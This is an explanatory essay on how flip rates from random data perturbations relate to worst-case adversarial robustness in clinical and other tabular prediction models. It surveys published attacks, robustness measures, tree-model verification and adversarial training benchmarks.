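Perciballi and colleagues conclude that protecting the informative species is not enough to keep a model stable. They regard the flips as a sign of fragility because the perturbed species should hardly matter. But their selection rule doesn't show that the perturbed species are uninformative, because it stops when the random forest has lost about 3 points of AUROC. On Cirrhosis 1, the forest could therefore still reach an AUROC of about 0.91 using only the perturbed species, without any of the 55 protected ones.

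Many species carry overlapping information, so removing a few loses little information if the others remain. A good model will use all of them. When a perturbation deletes or overwrites hundreds of columns, it removes real evidence, and some change in the predictions is justified. The problem is probably worst for bowel disease and obesity, where the selection rule protected only three species and one species, respectively. Perciballi and colleagues suspect that the signal for bowel disease is spread over many species, and they list the rule among the things to improve.

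The strongest perturbations also alter the data far more than a change of laboratory would. A more sensitive test would find some species that the old one missed, mostly in tiny amounts just above the detection limit. Zero imputation replaces zeros with values from the species' entire range, so the altered data can show a person with a large amount of a microbe they have never carried. Perciballi and colleagues propose drawing only from the lowest values. Until someone does this, the flip rates at mild levels are a better guide to the effect a new laboratory might have than the 55% and 85% at the strongest levels.

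The comparison between models is less affected by these objections, because all six received the same altered rows. Perciballi and colleagues checked whether the models' predictions moved in the same direction for the same people. For pairs among ContextTab, TabICL and TabPFN, and for ContextTab paired with the random forest, the typical rank correlation between their shifts was about 0.6 to 0.85. If a hospital used two of these models to check each other, both predictions would often change for the same patient, so their agreement would offer little reassurance. TabDPT's shifts were almost unrelated to those of the other models, which makes it more useful as a second opinion, although it was the most fragile of the six when zeros disappeared.

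## How does a flip rate differ from worst-case adversarial robustness?

The flip rates so far describe changes that nobody chose in order to alter the model's answer, whereas researchers studying adversarial robustness assume that someone picks the change for that purpose. The model's answer for the same patient can count as robust under one approach and not under the other.

The standard formulation of worst-case adversarial robustness comes from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), which Bellibatlu and colleagues name as one of their sources for the PFR.

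### What the adversary may do

Mądry and colleagues first fix the adversary's options. Each input x has a perturbation set, which contains every changed version of x that the adversary may choose. Usually these are all the inputs within some distance ε of x. If a change adds δⱼ to feature j, the two most common measures of distance are

ℓ∞ norm = the largest |δⱼ|

ℓ2 norm = √(Σ δⱼ²)

With ε = 0.1, the adversary can move every feature by up to 0.1 at once under the ℓ∞ norm. The ℓ2 norm limits the combined change, so the adversary can move a single feature by 0.1 or 20 features by 0.022 each. Neither norm suits a raw clinical table, where 0.1 means something different for creatinine and for age. Researchers usually standardise the columns first, so that 0.1 is a tenth of a standard deviation. As with random noise, the size of the change in the original units then depends on which patients are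 in the dataset.

The developer's goal is a min-max problem:

minimise over θ: the average over patients of [ the maximum over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, y is the patient's true outcome, and the loss L grows as the prediction gets worse. In the inner maximum, the adversary finds the change that raises the loss most for each patient, and in the outer minimum, the developer chooses parameters that keep these worst losses low. Training a model this way is called adversarial training.

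Mądry and colleagues prefer minimizing the worst-case loss over a set of changes to defending against particular attacks because it gives a broader guarantee. If the loss is low for every change in the set, no attack that stays inside the set can succeed, including attacks that nobody has invented yet.

### Searching for the worst change

Suppose a model calculates a patient's log-odds, z, by adding a constant to the sum of 20 standardised features, each with a weight of 1. One flagged patient's z is 1.0 above its value at the threshold. If the threshold is a risk of 0.20, this patient's risk score is 0.40, so the decision does not look close.

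Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the usual way to search for a damaging change. With an ℓ∞ limit of ε, it works as follows:

1. Start from a random row in the perturbation set.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss, which shows for each feature whether raising or lowering it would make the loss larger.
3. Move every feature by a small step α in its harmful direction.
4. Pull any feature that is now more than ε from its original value back to the limit. This is the projection.
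5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times. Then try other random starts and keep the most damaging row.

To look for flips instead of errors, the tester uses the model's original decision in place of the true outcome.

For the patient above, suppose ε is 0.1 and α is 0.04, and the attack starts from the original row to keep the arithmetic simple. The first step lowers all 20 features by 0.04, which cuts the patient's margin above the threshold from 1.0 to 0.2. The second step lowers the margin to −0.6, so the model no longer flags the patient. The third step would bring the total change in each feature to −0.12, but the projection limits it to −0.10, for a final margin of −1.0. The risk score falls from 0.40 to 0.08, although no feature moves by more than a tenth of a standard deviation.

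This model is linear, so the gradient has the same signs everywhere and a single step of size ε, known as the fast gradient sign method, would have found the same row. In a neural network the gradient varies with the input, and a longer search finds more errors. Mądry and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits and let the adversary change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The network classified 98.8% of the unaltered images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 93.2% under a 40-step search from one starting point, and to 89.3% under 100-step searches from 20 starting points. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, with changes of up to 8 on a scale of 255, accuracy was 87.3% without an attack, 56.1% after one step and 45.8% after 20.

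Those results are now out of date. Bunzel (2026) reports in *VanillaBench* that the most robust model on a public leaderboard for the same CIFAR-10 task classifies 75.28% of images correctly under a stronger standard attack and 93.6% without one. The best ordinary models reach 99.5% on unaltered images.

When PGD finds no damaging change, a better search might still find one, so a flip rate measured with PGD is a lower bound on the worst-case rate. Mądry and colleagues argue that this bound is close for neural networks, because searches from 100,000 random starts around the same image ended at similar losses, with no outliers. They concede that isolated points with higher loss could exist. PGD needs a useful gradient, and a tree model's score is flat between its cut-offs, so attacks on tree models have to search differently.

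### Why random noise misses what an adversary finds

If each of the patient's 20 features receives independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of σ = 0.1, some errors raise z and others lower it, so they partly cancel. The standard deviation of their sum is 0.1 × √20 = 0.447. The noise removes the flag only if it lowers z by more than 1.0, or 2.24 standard deviations, which happens about 1.3% of the time.

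| | Random noise, σ = 0.1 | ℓ∞ adversary, ε = 0.1 | ℓ2 adversary, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the change (ℓ2 norm) | About 0.447 | 0.447 | 0.1 |
| Effect on z | Standard deviation of 0.447 | −2.0 | −0.447 |
| Chance that the patient loses the flag | 1.3% | 100% | 0% |

The noise and the ℓ∞ adversary make changes of about the same length that differ only in direction. The adversary pushes all 20 features the same way, so the effects add up to 20 × 0.1 = 2.0. The noise pushes in a random direction, so its changes mostly offset each other and their combined effect is 0.447. The adversary's effect is larger by a factor of 2.0/0.447 = 4.47, or √20.

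The ℓ2 adversary fails because the same ε allows it less change. The shortest distance from a row to a linear model's decision boundary is the margin divided by the length of the weight vector, here 1.0/√20 = 0.224, so an ℓ2 adversary needs an ε slightly above 0.224. An ℓ∞ adversary needs only slightly more than 0.05, since 20 × 0.05 = 1.0. A worst-case result is therefore hard to interpret without the norm and the value of ε.

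With d equally weighted features, an ℓ∞ adversary moves z by √d times as much as random noise does. That ratio is 10 for 100 features and about 55 for the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, which helps explain why image networks can tolerate visible noise and still fail under changes too small to see. Clinical tables have fewer columns, and their weights are rarely equal. The more a model relies on a few features, the closer random noise comes to the worst case. If one of the 20 features had a weight of 10 and the others stayed at 1, noise would move z by 0.1 × √119 = 1.09 and the adversary would move it by 2.9, a ratio of only 2.7.

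*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) proves a more general version. To alter the prediction of a linear classifier with d inputs, a change in a random direction has to be about √d times as long as the shortest change that would alter it. The same holds for curved decision boundaries if the curvature is small enough. If an adversary can search only a random subspace with m of the d dimensions, the shortest change that works is longer by a factor of about √(d/m). An adversary confined to 1% of the dimensions therefore needs a change only about ten times as long as the shortest one in the full space, which in an image may still be hard to see.

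The same factor applies to an adversary who can alter only some columns in the example. With access to 5 of the 20 features, the shortest change that removes the patient's flag has a length of 0.447 instead of 0.224. If each feature can move by at most 0.1, those five features can shift z by at most 0.5, which is too little to remove the flag. The adversary would need to alter at least 11 features to remove it.

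The proof assumes a smooth decision boundary, so it doesn't cover tree models. A tree model's cut-offs can fall exactly on a common value, as XGBoost's probably did for the admission counts in the synthetic cohort. In that case, an adversary could flip at most about twice as many predictions as the faintest noise would.

### How the rates are ordered

The earlier chain of inequalities for a battery gains one more link if every perturbed row lies inside the patient's perturbation set:

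PSS ≤ highest PFR ≤ share flipped by any perturbation in the battery ≤ worst-case flip rate

The last step holds because an adversary could pick the perturbation that flipped the patient's prediction. So if a developer can prove that the worst-case flip rate is 4%, the model's PSS must be below 5% for any battery inside the set. Conversely, a PSS of 10% means that the worst-case flip rate is at least 10%.

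A low PSS provides almost no information about the worst case. If every patient in a hospital had a margin of 1.0 in the 20-feature model, noise would flip about 1.3% of predictions, while the ℓ∞ adversary could flip all of them.

The inequality holds only when the noise stays inside the perturbation set, and no bounded set contains all normally distributed noise. With 20 features and σ = ε = 0.1, the chance that every error stays within ±0.1 is only about 1 in 2,000. The adversary still had the larger effect in the example, but the inequality does not guarantee this. If a model has one feature with a weight of 1 and a flagged patient is 0.11 above the threshold, an adversary limited to 0.1 can never remove the flag, while noise with σ = 0.1 removes it 14% of the time.

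Letting the adversary make any change the noise could produce doesn't help, because a large enough change would flip almost any patient's prediction. Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021) point out in *Robustness between the worst and average case* that a worst case has no useful meaning under such noise. The share of patients flipped by at least one perturbation in the battery has a related problem, because it rises with the number of draws. If a tester draws the noise 100 times for the 20-feature patient, each draw has a 1.3% chance of removing the flag, but the chance that at least one does is 72%. With enough draws, that chance approaches 100%.

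Coding changes also violate the condition. The standard deviation of a yes-or-no column is at most 0.5, so losing a diabetes code moves that column by at least two standard deviations. An ℓ∞ set with ε = 0.1 excludes this change, so a model could have a worst-case flip rate of zero on that set and yet flip its predictions for many patients when their diabetes codes disappear. The chain applies only if the tester adds such changes to the perturbation set.

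### Robust error also counts ordinary mistakes

Research on adversarial robustness usually reports robust error (or robust accuracy, which is 1 minus robust error) instead of a flip rate. A patient counts towards robust error if the model gets at least one row in the perturbation set wrong, including the original row. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split it into two parts:

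robust error = clean error + share of patients who are correct but can be flipped

Clean error is the share of patients the model gets wrong without any change to their data. The split works because the model gets each patient in the total wrong either from the start or only after some allowed change.

In the earlier ten-patient example, the model is wrong about patients 2, 4 and 6, so the clean error is 30%. An adversary who could move any creatinine result by up to 0.2 mg/dL in either direction could remove the correct flag from patient 5, which would bring the robust error to 40%. The adversary could also flip the prediction for patient 6, so the worst-case flip rate is 20%. That second flip would correct a mistake, so it does not affect the robust error.

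When the new laboratory test lowered everyone's creatinine by 0.2, the prediction for patient 5 became wrong and the prediction for patient 6 became right, so accuracy stayed at 70%. Robust accuracy is lower, at 60%, because an adversary chooses the change separately for each patient and would leave patient 6's prediction wrong, so corrective flips never offset harmful ones.

A model can have a low robust error without being useful. On the Diabetes 130 data, a model that never flags anyone would have a robust error of about 11%, the share of stays that led to a readmission. Robust error also counts a missed readmission and an unnecessary phone call equally, whereas the hospital's low threshold implies that a missed readmission is worse.

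Zhang and colleagues use an extreme example with a single feature to show that accuracy and robustness can conflict. The true outcome alternates between 0 and 1 in strips of width ε. A perfect model has a clean error of 0 and a robust error of 100%, because a change of ε can take any point into a neighbouring strip. A model that always answers 1 has a clean error and a robust error of 50%. However, a point that crosses into the next strip has a different true outcome, so the perfect model is right to change its answer. In clinical terms, the perturbations don't preserve meaning. The same objection applies to an ℓ∞ adversary who shifts 20 laboratory results towards illness at once, because the new row may describe a sicker patient.

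### Measures between the average and the worst case

Rice and colleagues think that most people want something between the two extremes. An average can overlook a small but real region of bad changes, while a worst case can hinge on a change that would practically never happen. They propose a measure with an adjustable exponent q:

(average of L^q over random changes)^(1/q)

At q = 1, the measure is the average loss. As q grows, the largest losses count for more, and in the limit only the maximum matters. Suppose 99 out of 100 equally likely changes give a patient a loss of 0.1 and the last gives a loss of 5. The measure is 0.15 at q = 1 and 3.2 at q = 10, and it approaches 5 as q increases further.

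They applied it to three CIFAR-10 networks, with random changes of up to 0.03 per pixel value. Higher losses are worse.

| Training | q = 1 | q = 10 | q = 100 | q = 1,000 | Loss under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.453 | 0.841 | 2.718 | 4.991 | 18.142 |
| With random noise | 0.405 | 0.546 | 1.490 | 3.140 | 14.240 |
| Adversarial | 0.733 | 0.734 | 0.743 | 0.796 | 1.411 |

The adversarially trained network ranks worst of the three at q = 1 and best at q = 100, so which model looks most robust depends on how much weight the tester gives to rare bad changes.

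Robustness is hard to estimate at high values of q. With 500 random changes per image, the standard network's estimate at q = 1,000 was only 1.216, because random draws seldom hit the worst regions. Rice and colleagues got 4.991 with a sampling method that gradually moves towards changes with high losses. The exponent q also has no obvious clinical meaning, so a hospital would struggle to choose between q = 10 and q = 100.

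*Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) uses a tolerance ρ that is easier to interpret. The model fails on a patient only if it misclassifies the patient under more than a fraction ρ of random changes. If the original decision for the 20-feature patient is correct, noise makes it wrong 1.3% of the time, so the model passes on this patient at ρ = 0.05 and fails at ρ = 0.01. Hospital staff can discuss a tolerance of one in twenty or one in a hundred without knowing about norms.

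They also train models for this goal by drawing random changes for each training example and concentrating on the worst of them. With ρ = 0.05 and 100 draws, for example, the method would aim to reduce the average of the five highest losses. The next table shows some of their CIFAR-10 results, as percentages of images, with random changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value.

| Training | Correct when unaltered | Average accuracy under random changes | Correct for at least 99% of random changes | Correct under PGD |
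|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.38 | 91.31 | 79.17 | 1.25 |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 84.38 | 84.15 | 82.32 | 47.07 |
| Probabilistically robust | 93.82 | 93.77 | 88.55 | 0.71 |

The random changes here stay inside the adversary's perturbation set, so this is a fair test of how far a flip rate and worst-case robustness can differ. The third network withstands at least 99% of the random changes on almost nine images in ten, but its robust error under PGD is 99.3%. Zhang and colleagues' formula splits that error into 6.2% clean error and 93.1% correct answers that PGD can flip.

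Robey and colleagues regard adversarial training as too cautious because it gives up accuracy to guard against very rare changes. For two normally distributed groups, they prove that the accuracy lost by making a model robust shrinks towards zero as the number of features (d) grows, unless the tolerance is exactly zero. The loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, which is still 0.22 for 20 features, so the result is less reassuring for a clinical table than for an image.

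Both approaches require the tester to specify how likely each change is. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) proposes a conservative estimate of risk when those probabilities are unknown.

Randomized smoothing goes further and turns a test with random noise into a worst-case guarantee. In the method of Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, the original model classifies many noisy copies of an input, and the most common answer becomes the new decision. If the original model gives that answer with probability p, and there are only two possible answers, no change with an ℓ2 norm below

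R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the new decision. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve.

The 20-feature patient keeps the flag in 98.7% of the noisy copies, and Φ⁻¹(0.987) is about 2.24, so the radius is 0.1 × 2.24 = 0.224. This equals the distance to the boundary given earlier. The match is expected because Cohen and colleagues prove the formula by showing that, for a given p, a linear model is the easiest to attack. The guarantee is therefore exact for a linear model, and the true safe distance may be larger for other models.

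The tester has to estimate p from a limited number of copies. If 987 out of 1,000 keep the flag, a cautious estimate of p (the lower end of a one-sided 95% interval) is 0.979, and the radius drops to 0.20. The guarantee covers only the majority-vote decision, so the hospital would have to use that instead of the original model's decision. Normally distributed noise also makes little sense for a diabetes code that can only be 0 or 1.

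A published PFR cannot replace p in the formula because it is an average over patients. A PFR of 1.3% under random noise could mean that every patient's prediction has a 1.3% chance of flipping, or that the predictions for 1.3% of patients flip every time and the rest never do. In the second case, the two groups would have very different radii, and we couldn't tell from the average which patients belong to which group.

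### Which question fits a clinic?

For accidental changes, an average is usually more useful than a worst case. A hospital about to install a new data export wants to know how many phone calls will change, and the errors an export introduces are not chosen to do the most damage to each patient's prediction. If 20 laboratory errors are independent and equally likely to go in either direction, the chance that all of them go in the harmful direction is about one in a million. Bellibatlu and colleagues state that the PSS does not bound a model's behaviour over a norm-based perturbation set.

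Worst-case robustness matters most when someone benefits from a different score. If an insurer pays more for patients with higher predicted risks, the hospital gains from adding diagnosis codes. It also gains if regulators judge it on deaths relative to predicted risk. Patients may exaggerate symptoms if a score decides who gets a scarce treatment, and ward staff who are tired of alarms may learn which entries prevent them. The worst case matters less when a score only decides who gets a phone call from a nurse, because nobody has much reason to forge a creatinine result for that. When people do have a reason to change the score, an average over random changes would badly underestimate how much they can change it, because they keep the changes that work.

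A coder who learns by trial and error which codes raise the score is still weaker than the adversary of Mądry and colleagues, because the coder isn't computing gradients and probably finds only some of the damaging changes. The true risk then lies between the average and the worst case.

A worst-case limit can also help when there is no adversary, because it requires no assumption about how errors are correlated. The low flip rate of 1.3% depends on the errors being independent. If a laboratory fault gives every pair of errors a correlation of 0.2, the standard deviation of z rises from 0.447 to 0.98 and the patient loses the flag 15% of the time, or 31% if the errors are perfectly correlated. The effect is this large because all the weights are positive. In a model with mixed signs, some of the errors would cancel. A tester who doesn't know how the errors are related could easily report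 a flip rate that is far too low.

That limit is useful only if the perturbation set matches the changes that people and machines can make to a record. A coder can add a diagnosis but can't change a blood test result. An ℓ∞ set with ε = 0.1 instead allows the adversary to adjust every laboratory value slightly but not to add even one code.

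## What do attacks and adversarial training achieve on tabular models?

An attack that tests the worst case on a clinical table has to handle codes as well as laboratory values, keep related columns consistent, and work on tree models. Security researchers have built such attacks, mostly for credit, fraud and network data, and tested whether adversarial training protects against them. It often does, but a model can also look more robust because training has made it flag almost everyone.

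### Attacks that keep a record valid

Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, describe a valid row with four kinds of rules. They specify which columns the adversary can change, the range of each column, its type (such as whole numbers only), and how columns relate to each other. Ordinary PGD ignores such relationships. Their attack adds a penalty that measures how far a row is from obeying each rule:

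| Rule | Penalty |
|---|---|
| a must be at most b | max(0, a − b) |
| a must equal b | The difference between a and b, ignoring its sign |
| Two rules must both hold | The sum of their penalties |
| At least one of two rules must hold | The smaller of their penalties |

For example, a patient's lowest blood pressure of the day cannot exceed the highest, and a column for mechanical ventilation must contain 0 or 1. If a step of the attack produces a lowest pressure of 142, a highest of 138 and a ventilation value of 0.3, the penalty is 4 + 0.3 = 4.3. The attack maximises the loss minus this penalty, so it tends to produce rows that are both valid and misclassified.

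Penalties rarely make two values exactly equal, so the attack also repairs columns that depend on others. If a step lowers the 67-year-old woman's creatinine from 1.4 to 1.2, the repair changes her eGFR from 39 to 47. If the repair moves the row beyond the permitted distance, the attack pulls it back.

The full method, the Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA), has two stages. The first, CAPGD, is a gradient search with these penalties and repairs. It runs once from the original row and once from a random row nearby, starting with large steps and halving them when progress stalls. If CAPGD fails, CAA runs MOEVA, a genetic search that keeps a population of altered rows, combines and mutates them, and selects the ones that come closest to three goals: a wrong prediction, a small change and no broken rules. MOEVA is slower than CAPGD but needs only the model's scores.

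The next table shows results for two neural networks designed for tabular data. Simonetto and colleagues attacked only rows from the class that matters most, such as phishing addresses or intensive care patients who died. Each figure is the percentage of that class that the model still classifies correctly.

| Data and network | No attack | Older gradient attack | CAPGD | MOEVA | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
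| Phishing, TabTransformer | 93.6 | 91.9 | 10.9 | 18.2 | 8.9 |
| Botnet traffic, TabNet | 96.1 | 96.1 | 96.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Intensive care, TabTransformer | 75.5 | 75.2 | 48.0 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| Intensive care, TabNet | 79.7 | 76.0 | 10.2 | 13.9 | 5.3 |

A tester with only the older attack would have called all four models robust. CAA can also miss damaging changes if its genetic search is too short. A third network, RLN, detected 94% of the botnet traffic after 100 rounds of search, less than 40% after 200 rounds and none after 1,000.

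The results also depend on the permitted distance, which is an ℓ2 norm of 0.5 in the table. For TabTransformer in intensive care, the last figure is 61.9% at a distance of 0.25, 45.9% at 0.5 and 22.6% at 1. If the attack treats a yes-or-no column as 0 or 1, a limit of 0.5 rules out adding even one diagnosis code.

Real adversaries also differ in what they know. An earlier version of the work, *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2023), sets out ten scenarios that vary the adversary's access to the model, the training data and the rules of the table. A hospital coder, for example, would know the rules well but might see only the model's scores.

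### Costs in place of distances

Adding a diagnosis code takes much less effort than forging a blood test, but an ordinary norm doesn't reflect this difference. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, 2022) gives each change a cost and lets the adversary make any set of changes whose total cost is within a budget. The cost can be higher for raising a value than for lowering it. The paper does not require the true outcome to stay the same, because a successful fraud is a problem whether or not the outcome changes.

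Suppose an insurer pays a hospital extra for every patient above the threshold of 0.20. A patient has z = −2.20, which is a score of 0.10, and a dishonest coder considers three changes:

| Change | Effect on z | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Add a diabetes code | +0.40 | €10 |
| Record one more admission | +0.35 | €50 |
| Raise creatinine by 0.4 mg/dL | +0.20 | €500 |

Kireev and colleagues use a greedy search that repeatedly picks the change that raises the score most per euro. Here it first adds the diabetes code, which raises the score to 0.142, then one extra admission (0.190) and a second (0.250). The coder therefore gets the patient flagged for €110. The fraud loses €10 if the insurer pays €100 per flagged patient and earns €90 if it pays €200. Kireev and colleagues call this difference between gain and cost the adversary's utility.

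The search needs only the model's scores, so it also works on XGBoost. A greedy search can miss cheaper combinations, but in tests on fraud and bot detection, keeping the best 10 or 100 candidates at each step instead of one did not raise the success rate. A search of this kind did much worse when Simonetto and colleagues ran it with their distance limit instead of costs. On TabNet in intensive care, it ran for almost three hours and the model still identified 73.1% of deaths, while CAA reduced that share to 5.3% in 25 seconds. Kireev and colleagues had designed their method for a different setting.

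Their search is too slow for adversarial training, which needs thousands of damaging rows, so for training they use PGD to search a larger, smoother set that also contains impossible rows, such as a patient who is 40% diabetic. They also vary the budget according to how valuable each example is to an adversary. Training with the same budget for every example sometimes made models less robust against adversaries who pursue the most valuable cases. Training with individual budgets worked well against both kinds of adversary.

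### Why gradients fail on tree models

PGD has no gradient to follow on a tree model, because the score is flat between cut-offs. The single-split tree from earlier gives a risk of 0.30 if creatinine is at least 1.35 and 0.12 otherwise. At a creatinine of 1.4, the gradient is zero, even though lowering creatinine by 0.06 would remove the flag.

Silva and colleagues used AURORA to test CatBoost on network traffic. They left out one attack because CatBoost provides no gradients. Another, Zeroth Order Optimization, estimates the gradient by making small changes to the input and comparing the scores, but it did not change any predictions. A third attack, A2PM, changed 89.2% of predictions.

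Tree models have a compensating advantage, because a tester can sometimes prove that no damaging change exists. A tree divides all possible patients into boxes and gives everyone in a box the same score. For a single tree, the tester only has to find the boxes the adversary can reach and take the lowest score among them.

With several trees, the tester also has to check which boxes from different trees overlap. Suppose a forest averages the tree above with a second one that gives 0.30 if creatinine is below 1.45 and 0.12 otherwise. The woman's creatinine is 1.4, so her score is 0.30. An adversary can move her creatinine by up to 0.2 in either direction. The lowest score the adversary can achieve is (0.12 + 0.30)/2 = 0.21, so she keeps her flag. Averaging the lowest reachable score of each tree would give 0.12, low enough for her to lose the flag, but no creatinine value is both below 1.35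 and at least 1.45.

Taking the lowest score of each tree separately is fast and never misses a possible flip, but it can report flips that cannot happen. An exact check must rule out combinations of tree scores that no single input can produce. It usually does this with a mixed-integer program, an optimisation method that handles yes-or-no choices. Exact checks can become very slow for large forests because the number of combinations can grow exponentially with the number of trees.

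Developers can also make trees more robust during training. An ordinary algorithm chooses the cut-off that best separates patients with and without the event. A robust algorithm chooses the cut-off that would separate them best if any patient close enough to it could land on the wrong side, so it tends to place cut-offs in gaps in the data.

This should help with some ordinary noise too. A robust algorithm that allowed for small errors would put its split on the number of earlier admissions between 0 and 1, rather than at exactly 1, where Bellibatlu and colleagues' XGBoost model probably put it.

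A robust tree may lose useful information. If the adversary can change a patient's diabetes code in either direction, it can put every patient on either side of a split on diabetes, so that split does not help a robust tree.

### When an attack breaks the rules

*Tabular Bench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) used CAA to test more than 200 models, which combined five neural network designs with ordinary or adversarial training and with six ways of generating extra training data. Results for TabNet after ordinary training appear below for four of the five datasets. On the fifth, a malware dataset, the attacks hardly affected any model.

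| Dataset | Rows | Features | Rules | No attack | Attack that ignores the rules | Attack that follows the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet traffic | 198,128 | 756 | 360 | 96.1% | 96.1% | 0.0% |
| Loans | 1,220,092 | 28 | 9 | 67.4% | 67.4% | 0.4% |
| Phishing | 11,430 | 63 | 14 | 93.4% | 29.9% | 11.0% |
| Intensive care | 91,713 | 186 | 31 | 79.7% | 73.1% | 5.3% |

Simonetto and colleagues conclude that testing a model with attacks that ignore the rules overstates its robustness. These attacks mostly produce invalid rows, which the scoring counts as failed attacks, so the model looks safe.

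The conclusion therefore assumes that the hospital's software rejects impossible records. If it accepts them, an attack that ignores the rules can do at least as much damage as one that follows them. In Silva and colleagues' test, before the discount for invalid rows, the unrestricted attack changed almost twice as many predictions as its restricted version.

### Is the altered row plausible?

An attack can produce a valid row that still looks suspicious. *TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) measured both how often attacks succeed and how noticeable their changes are. It tested five attacks from image recognition on logistic regression and three neural networks, using 11 datasets and random noise for comparison. Its assessment of noticeability combined the size of the change, the number of columns affected, how unusual the new row is, and how much the attack alters columns that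 normally vary little.

PGD and two similar attacks succeeded often, but their changes were easy to notice. On a dataset about criminal reoffending, every row they produced was an outlier. DeepFool, which looks for the nearest point on the decision boundary, best balanced success with being hard to notice. On the one medical dataset, of 569 breast tumours, 67–93% of the rows produced by even the two least noticeable attacks were outliers. Many tumour measurements, such as radius and area, rise and fall together, so changing them separately soon creates an unusual row.

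In some tests, attacks succeeded less often when they were allowed to make larger changes. On the tumour data, one attack's success rate against a transformer network dropped from about 35% to almost zero. The model was no safer, because the larger limit still allowed every smaller change. The attack was taking steps that were too big, and He and colleagues fixed this by using more, smaller steps.

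Their results are harder to interpret because their formula for the success rate includes rows that the model got wrong before the attack. Logistic regression was 63.7% accurate on one physics dataset, so an attack that did nothing would have a success rate of about 36%.

They also combine the four measures of noticeability with a harmonic mean. They say this ensures that a weakness in any one measure shows, but it can hide poor results on three of the four, because low values are good here and a harmonic mean gives them the most influence. For example, an attack that scores 0.01 on one measure and 0.69 on the other three gets about 0.04.

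AURORA instead gives less weight to attacks whose changes are too large. It measures the distance between the original and altered rows and compares it with a limit:

limit = 2 × number of categorical columns + sum of the numeric columns' medians (ignoring minus signs)

An attack counts in full up to the distance limit, for a tenth at twice the limit, and for even less beyond that. AURORA also adds to the distance for invalid categories, such as a patient recorded as both male and female.

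A column's median is a poor guide to how much the column can plausibly change, because it describes a typical value rather than how much values vary, and it depends on the units. Without scaling, a median creatinine of 1.0 mg/dL adds 1 to the limit, but the same result in µmol/L adds 88. Silva and colleagues scale the columns first, so the median's contribution to the limit depends on the scaling method. If the hospital standardises its data, most medians are close to 0. If it rescales each column to run from 0 to 1, the contribution depends on the column's extremes. For creatinine values from 0.4 to 15 mg/dL, a median of 1.0 becomes 0.04, and a single typing error of 150 would reduce it to 0.004.

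Changing one category for another adds 2 to the distance, and the limit allows 2 for each categorical column, so category changes alone never exceed it. In the CatBoost test, the two categorical columns contributed 4 to a limit of about 4.03. A clinical table with two categorical columns would have a similar problem on a 0-to-1 scale. Moving a patient's creatinine from the lowest value in the dataset to the highest would add only 1 to the distance, so the attack would still count in full.

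AURORA then combines three results into a robustness score from 0 to 100:

score = 100 − (adjusted success rate + adjusted misclassification rate + relative loss of accuracy)/3

The first rate covers attacks that aim for a particular answer, and the second is a flip rate. The worst-case score uses the most damaging result for each part. The score was 100 − (84.5 + 89.2 + 88.6)/3 = 13, or "not robust", for attacks that followed the rules, and 100 − (0.1 + 0.1 + 81.1)/3 = 73, or "robust", for unrestricted attacks. Silva and colleagues warn that the second score is misleading and present it as an example of testing a model badly. It also shows a flaw in the formula, which does not discount the loss of accuracy for implausible rows, so a model could still score about 67 if an unrestricted attack made every prediction wrong.

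The standard score is an average over all the attacks, and it was 65 for the attacks that followed the rules. That average includes Zeroth Order Optimization, which failed completely. By the published figures, leaving it out would lower the score to about 54 and the rating from "robust" to "moderately robust". Including a failed attack can make the PSS look better in the same way.

The case study covers one model with four features. AURORA's validity checks apply only to categorical columns, so they would not detect an eGFR that is inconsistent with the patient's creatinine. Silva and colleagues suggest adding rules for related columns in future work.

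### Does adversarial training help?

On the loan data, adversarial training made some networks much more robust. The share of bad loans detected under attack rose from 0% to 63.0% for RLN and from 7.9% to 70.3% for TabTransformer. Their AUROC fell by less than 0.01.

The intensive care results are harder to interpret because the models also differed in how many patients they flagged. The next table compares ordinary training with adversarial training. The share of patients flagged is calculated from the published precision and recall and the 9% death rate.

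| Network | AUROC | Patients flagged | Deaths recognised | Deaths recognised under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 0.874 → 0.869 | 24% → 26% | 75.5% → 77.3% | 45.9% → 65.1% |
| RLN | 0.869 → 0.867 | 25% → 26% | 77.5% → 78.0% | 60.9% → 66.6% |
| VIME | 0.865 → 0.858 | 22% → 22% | 72.3% → 72.1% | 50.3% → 52.1% |
| STG | 0.866 → 0.865 | 27% → 15% | 77.6% → 62.6% | 63.8% → 45.2% |
| TabNet | 0.870 → 0.835 | 28% → 98% | 79.7% → 98.4% | 5.3% → 58.4% |

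Adversarial training clearly helped TabTransformer. Before the training, the attack could make the model miss 39% of the deaths it otherwise predicted correctly. Afterwards, the figure was 16%. The model ranked patients almost as well as before and flagged only slightly more of them.

TabNet seems to have improved even more, but it flagged 98% of patients, so it would be useless in a hospital. The benchmark measures accuracy only on patients who died, so flagging survivors doesn't lower a model's score. A model that flagged every patient, even under attack, would have perfect robust accuracy.

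STG, by contrast, seems to have become both less accurate and less robust, but its AUROC hardly changed. It flagged about half as many patients, so much of the difference could come from a shift in its risk scores relative to the threshold. A fairer comparison would reset each model's threshold so that all models flag the same share of patients, and then repeat the attacks.

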